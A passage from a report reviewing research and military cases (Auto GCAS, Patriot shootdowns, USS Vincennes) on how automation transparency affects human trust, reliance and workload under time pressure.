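Transparency can still be useful under pressure, despite this result. Suppose people with a sparse display judge 80 per cent of the advice correctly in 25 seconds and 70 per cent in 12. If a fuller display raises both figures by 5 points, it helps at either speed, but people still lose 10 points when they have to hurry. To offset the time pressure, the display would have to help more at 12 seconds than at 25. Tatasciore and Loft found no greater benefit under time pressure, and suggest that the pressure interferes with how people process the extra information.

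In a later version of the task, reported in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), the adviser compared two vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them. Each criterion had a percentage weight, and conditions along the route, such as rain, could raise or lower a vehicle's scores. The sparse display showed these weights. The fuller one also showed which vehicle the adviser rated better on each criterion, with bar graphs of the scores and of every condition it had taken into account.

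If the map showed rain on a vehicle's route but the graph left it out, an attentive person could conclude that the adviser had not accounted for the rain. This kind of explanation is useful because people can check it against the map. But they have to compare the two and work out whether the mistake is large enough to change the answer. In a tenth of the missions in which the advice was right, the adviser had made an error that did not change the answer.

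### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Tatasciore and colleagues ran two experiments with this task, one with 73 students and a 24-second limit, the other with 88 students and a 30-second limit. The adviser was right on 80 per cent of missions. In the first experiment, students accepted correct advice 92 per cent of the time with the fuller display and 88 per cent with the sparse one. With the fuller display, they were no better at rejecting wrong advice and were more inclined to agree with the adviser.

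Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such choices, separates people's ability to tell right advice from wrong from their general readiness to agree:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

H is the share of right advice that people accept, and F is the share of wrong advice they accept. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means people are better at telling right advice from wrong, and a more negative c means they are more inclined to accept advice, whether right or wrong.

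In the first experiment, c averaged −0.48 with the fuller display and −0.30 with the sparse one, and d′ did not differ significantly. Putting these values of c and the acceptance rates into the second formula gives a rough estimate of how often students accepted wrong advice:

| | Sparse display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 88% | 92% |
| Wrong advice accepted (estimate) | 28% | 33% |
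| Correct decisions if 80% of advice is right | 85% | 87% |
| Correct decisions if 50% of advice is right | 80% | 80% |

The estimate treats group averages as if they came from one person, and the difference in accepting wrong advice was not statistically significant. Still, it shows how a display can improve overall accuracy mainly by making people agree more often with an adviser that is usually right. With a less reliable adviser, the same change in behaviour would not help. Even at 80 per cent reliability, the fuller display would do more harm than good if accepting wrong advice were more than about three and a half times as harmful as rejecting right advice, as it probably is when accepting wrong advice means driving a vehicle into a minefield and rejecting right advice means sending the slower vehicle.

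The same group's other experiments are more favourable to transparency. Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six experiments with this kind of task and found that a fuller display helped people tell right advice from wrong. It also sped up correct decisions, lowered perceived workload, and raised trust. But people told right from wrong better because they accepted more of the right advice. They were again no better at rejecting wrong advice, and again more inclined to agree. The six experiments came from one research group using much the same task, so they are weaker evidence than six independent ones.

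One of the group's papers, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, reports that greater transparency improved every outcome it measured. According to the paper, three reviews, including one by Sargent and colleagues, also found that transparency can make people's use of automation more accurate. The reviews covered work in fields such as air traffic control, robotics, and search and rescue. Tatasciore and colleagues summarise them similarly, adding that transparency usually improves accuracy without slowing decisions or increasing workload.

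The evidence on rejecting wrong advice is less consistent. Van de Merwe and colleagues' systematic review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describes an experiment in which transparency improved both correct acceptances and correct rejections. It also describes some evidence that operators started evasive manoeuvres sooner when their aircraft faced a hazard. But Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, cite studies that found no benefit, and one in which a bias towards agreeing made people less accurate. The average result across all of these studies could be positive even if transparency didn't help the commander notice that the robot had retreated from a mirror, which is the outcome that matters most to her.

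People may also rely on an explanation instead of checking the recommendation. In Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues' *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), people could verify the adviser's recommendation with a calculator for a small financial penalty. Those with the more transparent display checked less often. Their decisions were no more accurate, and their workload was no different.

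Checking less can be sensible if the display already shows what the calculator would. But an explanation generally comes from the same sensors and software as the advice, so both can contain the same error, which a person would find only by looking through the door.

### What seven thermal images are worth

Raw sensor data avoids part of this problem because people can interpret it themselves. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (*Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, 2020) tested this kind of data in a game that resembles the doorway example. Players had to search 15 buildings per mission as fast as possible, and some buildings contained gunmen. A robot surveyed each building first and recommended light or heavy armour. Searching in heavy armour took 7 seconds and was always safe. Searching in light armour took 3 seconds, but a player who met gunmen lost another 20 seconds to injury.

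Half the buildings contained gunmen. The robot was right 70 per cent of the time, but players did not know this. Each player completed one mission at each of three transparency levels. At the lowest level, the robot reported whether it had detected gunmen and recommended armour. The middle level added a bar showing how much danger its sensor had registered. The highest level also showed seven thermal images from inside the building.

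Akash and colleagues recruited 221 people online and dropped 25 who took unusually long to respond. Players made the best decisions when they saw the thermal images and the worst when they saw only the recommendation, but the images also slowed them down.

We can work out from the game's rules how much players should have relied on the robot. When the robot reports that a building is safe, there is a 30 per cent chance that gunmen are inside. Light armour then adds an average of 9 seconds (3 + 0.3 × 20), while heavy armour adds 7. A player with no other information should therefore wear heavy armour even when the robot recommends light.

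| How the player chooses armour | Average time per building, excluding the time to decide |
|---|---|
| Always light | 13 s |
| Always follow the robot | 8 s |
| Always heavy | 7 s |
| Always right | 5 s |

A player who trusted the robot completely would have been slower than one who ignored it. Light armour saves time only if the chance of gunmen is below 20 per cent, and the robot was not reliable enough to establish that by itself. Thermal images could help players identify safe buildings, but even perfect knowledge would save only 2 seconds per building compared with always wearing heavy armour. Images that take more than 2 extra seconds to interpret are therefore not worth looking at for a player who cares only about total time.

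### A robot that decides how much to show

Because the images improved decisions but took extra time, Akash and colleagues designed a program that chooses the transparency level for each building. It treats the player's trust and workload as each either high or low. Nobody can observe these states directly, so the program infers them from the player's behaviour. It assumes that trust affects only whether the player follows the recommendation, and that workload affects only how long the player takes to respond.

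Before each building, the program estimates how likely each combination of trust and workload is. Its inputs also include the robot's next recommendation and whether the previous one was right. It uses data from earlier players to model how these conditions and the transparency level tend to change a player's trust and workload. For example, in most situations, players with high trust were most likely to lose it after seeing the thermal images, presumably because the images sometimes revealed that the robot was wrong.

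The program shows the level with the best expected score, then watches the response and updates its estimate with Bayes' rule:

new probability of a state = (chance of this response in that state × predicted probability of that state) ÷ (sum of the same product over all states)

For example, the model gives a new player an 87.1 per cent chance of having high trust. Players with high trust reject a recommendation 2.13 per cent of the time, and those with low trust reject it 99.71 per cent of the time. Suppose 87.1 per cent is also the prediction for the current building, and the player rejects the robot's advice. The probability of high trust becomes

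(0.871 × 0.0213) ÷ (0.871 × 0.0213 + 0.129 × 0.9971) = 13 per cent.

In this model, one refusal is enough to change a player's estimated trust from probably high to probably low, so "trust" means little more than whether the player is currently following the robot. The estimate would drop in this way even if a player who generally trusts the robot refused to follow it only because they saw a gunman in one of the images. Response times have a similar but weaker effect on estimated workload. A response faster than about 1.2 seconds makes low workload more likely, and a slower one makes high workload more likely.

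The score that the program tries to maximise has two parts:

score = ζ × (decision score) + (1 − ζ) × (speed score)

The decision score is the negative of the expected seconds lost to searching and injury, and the speed score is the negative of the expected seconds spent deciding. The weight ζ sets how much the decision score matters relative to the speed score. The program also includes later buildings, giving each one 15/16 of the weight of the one before. To keep the calculation manageable, it treats the player's true state as known after the next step.

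Akash and colleagues tried three values of ζ:

| ζ | Cost of a second lost through the armour decision, relative to a second spent deciding | When the program shows thermal images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Equal | Never |
| 0.91 | About 10 times as high | When high trust is very likely |
| 0.95 | 19 times as high | More often |

The first row fits the earlier calculation. According to the model, players take an average of 0.7 seconds to respond when their workload is low and 3.0 seconds when it is high. If the images raise a player's workload from low to high, they add 2.3 seconds, which is more than the 2 seconds a player with perfect knowledge could save compared with always wearing heavy armour.

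With the higher weights, the program shows the most information to people who seem to trust the robot most. The images are meant to make a compliant player stop and look, so a fall in trust can be a sign that the images are working. A designer who wanted high trust ratings might instead show reasons to doubters.

Akash and colleagues tested the program on two more groups of players, with 100 and 97 people after exclusions. The quality and speed of their decisions both fell between those of players given constant low and constant high transparency. At a ζ of 0.91, players made better decisions than with constant medium transparency but took longer. Designers who use the program still have to trade speed for accuracy, but they can choose how much.

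The model may also fail to capture how players respond when the display keeps changing from one building to the next, because Akash and colleagues fitted it to missions in which transparency stayed the same. A changing display would be less predictable for soldiers, who might waste time looking for a picture that the program has left out.

This game penalised slowness but had no hard deadline, so a player could spend five seconds on the thermal images and still use what they showed. A commander at the door who spends five seconds on them has no time left to act, so the earlier break-even rule for explanations fits her decision better than this game does.

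### An explanation that led into quicksand

An explanation can preserve people's trust without giving them any way to tell whether the robot is right. *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) sent 82 people, mostly university students, on a virtual military mission with a four-legged robot. They had to follow it to a scheduled helicopter supply drop and count suspicious barrels on the way. In a training mission, the robot led them across a river by a bridge, as a video had shown it would. In the next mission, it left the planned route.

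The robot gave half the participants spoken updates throughout. At the turn, it said it had detected a faster route because the river had dried up. For the other half, it turned without speaking. Participants could not see the river at that point, so they could not check the claim.

Immediately after the turn, people who had heard the explanation rated the robot's trustworthiness 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who had not. Trust had fallen among people with the silent robot and held steady among those who heard the explanation. Half of each group then learned that the detour had worked and the team had arrived two minutes early. The rest learned that quicksand had blocked the riverbed and the mission had failed. Final ratings were 1.6 points higher after success than after failure, and the explanation did not significantly change the effect of the outcome.

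Just before learning the outcome, people who had heard the explanation trusted the robot about equally whether it was leading them to the supplies or into quicksand. The explanation was the same in both cases, so they had little basis for telling a good detour from a bad one, and it raised trust in both equally. Kox and colleagues accurately describe the explanation as preventing a loss of trust, but whether that was desirable depends on whether the robot was right.

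The experiment did not measure reliance, because participants had to stay close to the robot whatever they thought of it. They also had no deadline for judging the explanation, and the program paused whenever they rated their trust. The robot's 18-word message takes about 7 seconds to say at 150 words a minute. Someone walking through open country has time to listen, but the commander would have to act before the robot finished.

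Listening to the updates did not seem to burden people. They rated their workload similarly with and without the updates, and counted barrels with similar accuracy. The counting task makes this better evidence than a questionnaire alone, although the updates were few and the counting was not urgent. There is also some doubt about whether the reason or the speech itself preserved trust, because only one of the two robots spoke. But Kox and colleagues point out that speech had no effect on trust during the training mission, when the robot did what people expected.

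During training, people who already knew the route gained no extra trust from hearing the robot announce each stage of it. Kox and colleagues attribute this to the information people had received beforehand, which left little for the updates to add. The robot was predictable, in this report's sense, until it turned, and its explanations affected trust only after that.

In *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human–Robot Interaction* (2020), a US Army study of a robot that accompanies an infantry squad, Wright, Chen and Lakhmani found that the robot's errors lowered people's confidence even when it showed its reasoning. This is roughly what calibration requires, since people should trust a robot less after it makes mistakes, even if it explains itself well. In earlier Army experiments on routing a convoy, giving people more of the software's reasoning did not always help.

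### Does the extra information add to workload?

Soldiers usually have other things to do while they judge a machine. For the US Army report *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested 24 Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators had to simultaneously answer radio calls, keep a moving circle on target, manage fuel, and press a button when a warning light came on. The lights went out after 5 seconds. Software estimated how busy the aviator was and could take over some of these tasks, performing them at roughly 80 per cent.

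In half the sessions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the software would step in, and let the aviators adjust how it made decisions. Vogl and colleagues separately varied whether the aviator or the software decided on a handover. The software either turned a switch red to suggest taking over a task, or took the task over automatically.

The report's summary says that the panel raised workload and made multitasking less efficient, and recommends hiding it by default. But the averages in the same report don't fit this account well:

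| Average across both kinds of handover | Panel hidden | Panel visible |
|---|---|---|
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Understanding of the current situation, from 0 to 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Anticipation of what would happen next, from 0 to 1 | 0.29 | 0.63 |

The workload ratings are nearly identical, and multitasking appears to have been better with the panel. According to the summary, the aviators also anticipated events better without the panel, but the averages show that they did much better with it. Only the figures for understanding agree with the summary. The multitasking discrepancy may come from the scoring, since the report reverses some scores so that higher numbers mean more workload. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the experiment is equally poor evidence that transparency overloads pilots or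 that it helps them.

The results for handovers are more consistent. Aviators trusted the software more when it asked before taking over, while the panel had no significant effect on trust. They also averaged 69 on the radio task when they could accept or refuse a handover, compared with 44 when they could not. Having some control over the machine may have mattered more to them than seeing how it worked. But accepting a suggestion takes time, and the aviators could let one wait for a few seconds without anyone getting hurt.

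### How short were the deadlines?

Most of these experiments had no deadline or gave people several times as long as the commander has. The table shows how greater transparency affected each of the four outcomes.

| Experiment | Time limit for judging advice | Trust | Correct reliance | Decision time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tatasciore and Loft | 12 or 25 s | Higher | Better, but did not offset the shorter limit | Set by the experiment | Did not offset the shorter limit |
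| Tatasciore and colleagues, first experiment | 24 s | Not compared | More right advice accepted; wrong advice rejected no better | No clear change | Not compared |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, second experiment | 30 s | No clear change | More right advice accepted; wrong advice rejected no better | Shorter | No clear change |
| Akash and colleagues | None, but slowness cost points | Often lower (inferred from behaviour) | Better | Longer | Often higher (inferred from response time) |
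| Kox and colleagues | None | Higher after the unexpected turn | Not measured | Not measured | No change |
| Vogl and colleagues | 5 s for warning lights | No significant change | Not measured as right or wrong acceptance | Not measured | Unclear |

Only Tatasciore and Loft varied the deadline, and their shorter limit was still three times the commander's four seconds. Extending their result to the door would be risky. Four seconds might be too short for an explanation to help at all. But comparing three bar graphs with a map is harder than looking at a picture of a wire, so a much simpler display might still help.

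*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that telling people whether the adviser was somewhat or highly confident did not improve their accuracy, while the fuller display did. A designer could try to fit a reason into four seconds by cutting it to a word or two, such as "highly confident", but the part of an explanation that takes longest to read may also help the most, at least when people have enough time to read it.

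The opposite approach is to hide the details until someone asks for them. Tatasciore and colleagues let students choose between the sparse and fuller displays on each mission. They chose the fuller one on 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second, though its only drawback was the effort of reading it. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 students never chose it.

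They sensibly chose it more often for missions they thought were difficult. But they asked for it about equally often on missions labelled high-risk and low-risk, even though a mistake on a high-risk mission cost them more of their bonus. Overall, being able to choose did not make their use of the advice more accurate. This arrangement would work badly for the mirror problem, because a commander asks for reasons when a case looks hard to her, and a robot backing away from a supposed tripwire may look like an easy case.

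### Reasons work better after practice

The second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues also shows how the benefit of a fuller display changes with experience. Students completed three blocks of 50 missions, with the display arranged differently in each. Among those who used a fixed display in the first block, it made no difference whether the display was sparse or full. In the third block, after 100 missions, those with the fuller display were better at telling right advice from wrong and reached correct decisions faster. Both differences were moderate, at about 0.6 standard deviations.

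These comparisons were between different groups of only about 29 students each, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But the pattern is plausible. People seeing the graphs for the first time have to work out what each bar means, and after enough practice they can go straight to the missing rain symbol. Tatasciore and colleagues likewise suggest that people need consistent practice to develop shortcuts for using the extra information. Their first experiment mixed sparse and full displays at random, and the full displays did not improve discrimination.

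Some people may benefit more than others from seeing a robot's reasons. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) links the ability to use transparency to attention control, the capacity to stay focused on relevant information and ignore distractions. It suggests considering this capacity when choosing and training operators. An army could do so for the few people who supervise drones from a control room, but it can't easily choose section commanders by how well they read a robot's screen. Gunfire would also strain anyone's attention, including that of soldiers who did well on a test in a quiet laboratory.

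Training with the display is probably the more practical remedy. At two minutes a door, a section could practise reading the robot's screen at 100 doors in three hours and 20 minutes.

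## What have fast military systems in service shown?

The US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in F-16s since 2014. The system takes control from the pilot and pulls the aircraft out of a dive just before it would hit the ground, leaving the pilot less than a second to object. Some units initially flew with it switched off, but within a few years almost all pilots trusted it. Air defence crews have shot down friendly aircraft and an airliner, even though they sometimes had a minute or more to question their systems' output.

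### Warnings that pilots learned to ignore

Flying into the ground caused 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force Magazine, often because the pilot was disoriented or had blacked out in a hard turn. Amy Burns, who managed the collision avoidance programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told the magazine that engineers had put six different warning systems on the F-16 without changing the accident rate per flight hour.

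A ground-collision warning can't help an unconscious pilot. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012) explain in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* that it also has to come early enough for a conscious pilot to notice it, react and pull up. Pilots who are flying low on purpose therefore hear warnings when nothing is wrong, and learn to ignore them. Griffin and colleagues, who worked for the manufacturer Lockheed Martin and the Air Force laboratory, add that extra training did not prevent the crashes either.

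An automatic recovery doesn't have to leave the pilot time to react, so it can start much later than a warning. To find out how much later, test pilots flew towards the ground at many dive and bank angles and pulled up when they reached their limit of comfort. They rated their anxiety afterwards, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. Burns put their limit at about 1.5 seconds from impact. Her team set the system to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain. If both figures refer to the same final moment, the computer acts 0.7 to 1.25 seconds later than an alert pilot would.

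*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) defines the "nuisance budget" as the time from when pilots would no longer consider a recovery a nuisance to when the aircraft's hardest possible recovery would only just clear the ground. The system has to begin its recovery within that interval.

Waiting also makes an activation more likely to be necessary, because a pilot who still hasn't pulled up by then is quite likely to be in trouble. Suppose, for illustration, that a pilot blacks out in one low dive out of 10,000. A system that acted a few seconds earlier might interrupt one ordinary dive in 100, which makes about 100 needless recoveries for every necessary one. If it waits until all but one in 10,000 alert pilots have pulled up, there is about one needless recovery for every necessary one.

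The pilot has almost no time to veto the computer at the end. With a quarter of a second left, even the participants in the reaction-time experiment, who only had to press a button, would barely have started to move. But the pilot loses little, because the computer makes only a decision that the pilot has already failed to make in time. A pilot who objects to this can disable the system in advance.

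### One manoeuvre and two arrows

Auto GCAS uses satellite and inertial navigation to locate the aircraft on a digital terrain map. It then scans a fan-shaped area of the map ahead, or an octagon if the aircraft is diving steeply and could pull out in any direction. It divides the area into strips and keeps the highest point in each to form a simple profile of the ground. It also predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity (5 g). If any part of that path touches the profile, the flight computer starts the manoeuvre.

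The designers required the system first to do no harm, second not to interfere with the mission, and third to prevent collisions. It therefore stays inactive if a recovery might endanger the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission. Under this ranking, some pilots will still hit the ground, but a more protective system might have been switched off, as its predecessors were.

Pilots could foresee the recovery maneuver because it resembled what they had trained to do. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who named the familiar 5 g pull-up as a reason for trusting the system. They also wanted the recovery to be aggressive, since a gentle one would have to begin earlier and would interfere with their flying. Avoiding false alarms mattered most to them. Seeing the aircraft's high reliability in testing also helped them trust the system.

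The system also gives pilots a little transparency. Two chevrons on the head-up display, which projects symbols into the pilot's forward view, move towards each other as a recovery approaches. In the three-level model, they show what will happen next (level 3) but not why (level 2). The pilot can see from the gap roughly how close the computer is to taking over, without having to read anything.

Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots who could see from the chevrons exactly how much room was left might fly lower than before and treat a safety system as a combat tool. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) likewise found in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* that the display could change how pilots flew on operations. The designers had assumed that pilots would fly as they had before the system existed.

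Related systems balance flexibility and predictability differently. The F-22's programme office kept the automatic recovery but replaced terrain scanning with a preset altitude. A fixed altitude is easier for pilots to remember, but in a fast, steep dive recovery may begin too late, so the F-16 system uses time instead. A companion system for avoiding other aircraft, still in flight testing when Burns spoke to the magazine, could choose among nine manoeuvres and had to coordinate its choice with the other aircraft's computer. Pilots would know that a manoeuvre was coming but could less easily predict which one.

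### How F-16 pilots came to trust it

Researchers followed operational F-16 pilots for three years after the system entered service. Slides by Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarise the results:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey responses | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Interviews | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
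| Activation rate | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |

The activation rate is apparently the share of pilots who had experienced an automatic recovery. If so, most pilots in the third year trusted the system without ever having experienced one.

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, early errors made them uncertain, and some units flew with it switched off. Ho and colleagues describe a healthy scepticism in that year's interviews. Pilots generally blamed faults on hardware, and their trust depended on how well the system performed. They already liked the chevrons, which made the system more predictable.

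Trust grew partly through stories. A video of the system saving a student pilot spread among the squadrons, and Lyons calls it a tipping point. The video is strong evidence that the system can work but weaker evidence of how often it does, because squadrons are much more likely to share a rescue than an ordinary flight. Pilots also began to practise with a related function that let them start the recovery themselves, so they could learn how it felt before an emergency.

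By the third year, instructors had made the chevrons part of training for strafing, in which a pilot dives at a ground target and fires the aircraft's gun. This use may be sensible, but it is rather close to what Lyons and colleagues had worried about. Strafing had caused complaints before. A pilot quoted by Fighter Sweep, a military aviation blog, counted three nuisance recoveries in 1,000 flying hours. He said that a pilot would trigger one by attacking too slowly at a shallow angle or too fast at a steep one, but would have no trouble "on the numbers". One pilot's count is weak evidence about the fleet, but his account illustrates how someone who knows a system well can find it predictable, since he could say which attacks would set it off.

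The study had weaknesses. Fewer pilots took part each year, and the slides don't show how many took part in more than one year. Lyons also works for the laboratory that developed Auto GCAS, but he reported early distrust and units that switched the system off, which suggests that his position did not make him hide bad news. The surveys also measured trust rather than reliance, which for Auto GCAS mainly means leaving it on. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019), an analysis of survey answers from 142 F-16 pilots, found that pilots' use of the system depended strongly on how useful they thought it was. Ease of use was only moderately related to perceived usefulness.

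The saves are the best evidence that pilots were right. In an account published by Air Force Reserve Command, a pilot with the call sign Ocho described blacking out in a turn without the tunnel vision that usually warned him. He woke to hear his instructor repeating "recover", was confused for about a second, and then saw the ground coming up fast. The computer had already intervened. Even when the system acts at its earliest, only 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain, which is less than the time Ocho spent confused.

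The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, most recently in July 2020. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* claims 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, which is consistent with the older official count. Neither source counts needless recoveries or crashes that the system failed to prevent. Some of the pilots might also have pulled up without the system. The first pilot it saved was conscious enough to help, and pulled 7 g compared with the computer's 5 g.

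### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

Patriot, the US Army's air defence system, can engage aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where it is much easier to mistake one object for another.

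On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's radar display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery's crew. The system sent an identification signal and got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

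The British Ministry of Defence's summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), lists eight groups of contributory factors. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power loss that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification mode. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

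The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the crew had no way to foresee that. Their training had covered generic threats and had not focused on false alarms.

The Patriot crew had a minute to decide, fifteen times as long as the commander has at the door. The extra time did not help much, because the evidence that could have corrected the machine was somewhere else. A display that explained the classification might have shown, correctly, that the object was descending fast and had not identified itself, but those facts would have made the crew more likely to fire.

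How much they should have trusted the symbol also depended on how many friendly aircraft flew past. Suppose, using invented figures, that one friendly flight in 5,000 has a dead transponder and matches the criteria, and that the computer recognises every real missile. If 5,000 friendly flights pass for each missile fired at the battery, the symbol is right half the time. If 50,000 pass, it is right about one time in 11. The same software can therefore deserve trust in one war and not in another. The inquiry similarly said that the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

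The accident had eight groups of contributing factors, so nobody can say how much of it was due to misplaced trust. A working transponder would have prevented it, and a delay probably would have too. The accident therefore offers lessons about both automation and radios. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an identification signal with a controller after take-off, and that Tornado crews get a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

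### The order that fired a missile

The Army immediately made its own change. Commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired, so batteries kept their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. According to Hawley, radar interference then produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant for the crews to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode with a target on the screen, so the first launcher to become ready fired. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

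The standby rule was meant to give people more time to veto, and it did so by changing the meaning of a familiar order. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Each part of the system behaved consistently, but the people in charge could not predict what the system would do because that depended on a combination of settings in different places.

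An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not ended the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight. He thinks the Army had trusted the system naively and had then cut its crews' experience and training after the 1991 Gulf War. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) partly supports him. According to the briefing, officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened.

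Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he had reason to see the shootdowns as proof he was right. But the British inquiry reached much the same conclusion about training. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, also investigated. Its full report is classified, but according to SpaceNews, the board said in a public summary that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a larger part in choosing targets. The board also blamed poor identification systems. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the panel calling the problem "not exactly a surprise".

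Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reported that the same panel called Patriot a "substantial success" because it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles. Counting the two friendly aircraft it shot down, 2 of 11 engagements (18 per cent) were disastrous. In a third incident, a Patriot radar wrongly tracked an American fighter, and the pilot, who also had only the machine's behaviour to go on, bombed the radar.

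After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This removed the risk of another hasty launch, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission. Hawley says the restriction in effect took Patriot out of the fight. The Army later added more oversight to the chain of command, included similar incidents in training and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. As of 2017, however, it had not made training substantially longer, and crews in tests still made the same sort of mistake when events did not go as scripted.

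### The airliner over the Strait of Hormuz

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake and shot down Iran Air Flight 655 about seven minutes after it took off, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner left Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used.

The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the aircraft correctly. According to the US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the system's recordings showed it climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian transponder code. But crew members told their captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter, and then that it was descending towards the ship. An operator had probably picked up a military code from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Once the crew expected an attack, they seem to have interpreted later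 information to match that expectation.

Aegis gave the crew numbers, not a judgement that the aircraft was an airliner, so it would be a little too simple to say that they rejected the machine's judgement. The large screens did not display altitude. An operator had to read it from a small console display and compare successive readings to work out whether the aircraft was climbing. The information was available throughout, which would formally count as transparency, but the crew had to piece it together during a gun battle. Fogarty's report recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, and the Navy later funded research into decision-making under stress.

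A general instruction to trust automation more would have prevented the Vincennes disaster, because the crew should have believed their system. It would also have made the Patriot disaster more likely, because that crew already trusted theirs too much. An instruction to trust automation less would have had the opposite effect.

Published cases also give a distorted picture of how often people rely on these systems correctly. The case histories in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, are all wrongful shootdowns: Flight 655, the Patriot shootdowns, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner in 2020. If a crew had looked again and held its fire, there would probably have been no inquiry. Auto GCAS has the opposite bias, since its best-known cases are rescues.

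### Protection too fast for a crew to approve

Active protection systems on vehicles leave a crew even less to judge. Israel's army has fitted Trophy, made by the Israeli company Rafael, to its Merkava tanks, and reported the system's first combat interception near the Gaza Strip in 2011. Radar tracks an incoming rocket, a computer works out whether it will hit, and if so, a launcher fires a burst of small projectiles at it. All of this can happen in the third of a second that a rocket needs to cross a public square.

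The crew can predict how the system will respond but not when. They therefore rely on drills for switching it on and off, and on safety zones around the vehicle where soldiers on foot must not stand while the system is armed. Neither precaution requires anyone to understand why the system fired. Safety zones are a drawback for infantry, who often walk close to tanks for cover.

To be 95 per cent confident from test firings that a system works at least 99 times in 100, testers need about 300 successes in a row, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. Even that result would apply only to the kinds of rocket, angle and street tested. Combat adds more varied evidence, but armies have good reason to keep failures secret from their enemies, and manufacturers have an interest in publicising successes.

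### Robots and self-guiding drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, soldiers use ground robots to carry supplies, lay mines and bring back the wounded. In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade said it had successfully attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region, with only ground robots and drones. People controlled these machines remotely, so soldiers who depend on such a robot rely more on its radio link, its tracks and its distant driver than on any decision it makes. A wounded soldier may also have no other way out, so riding on a robot is poor evidence of trust in it.

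Some attack drones guide themselves in the final approach. The operator marks a target on the video, and software then keeps the drone pointed at it. If the drone is 300 metres away and flies at 30 metres a second, the operator has up to 10 seconds to watch and call off the attack. But crews want this function mainly because jamming often cuts the link near the target, and once the link fails, the operator can no longer call off the attack.

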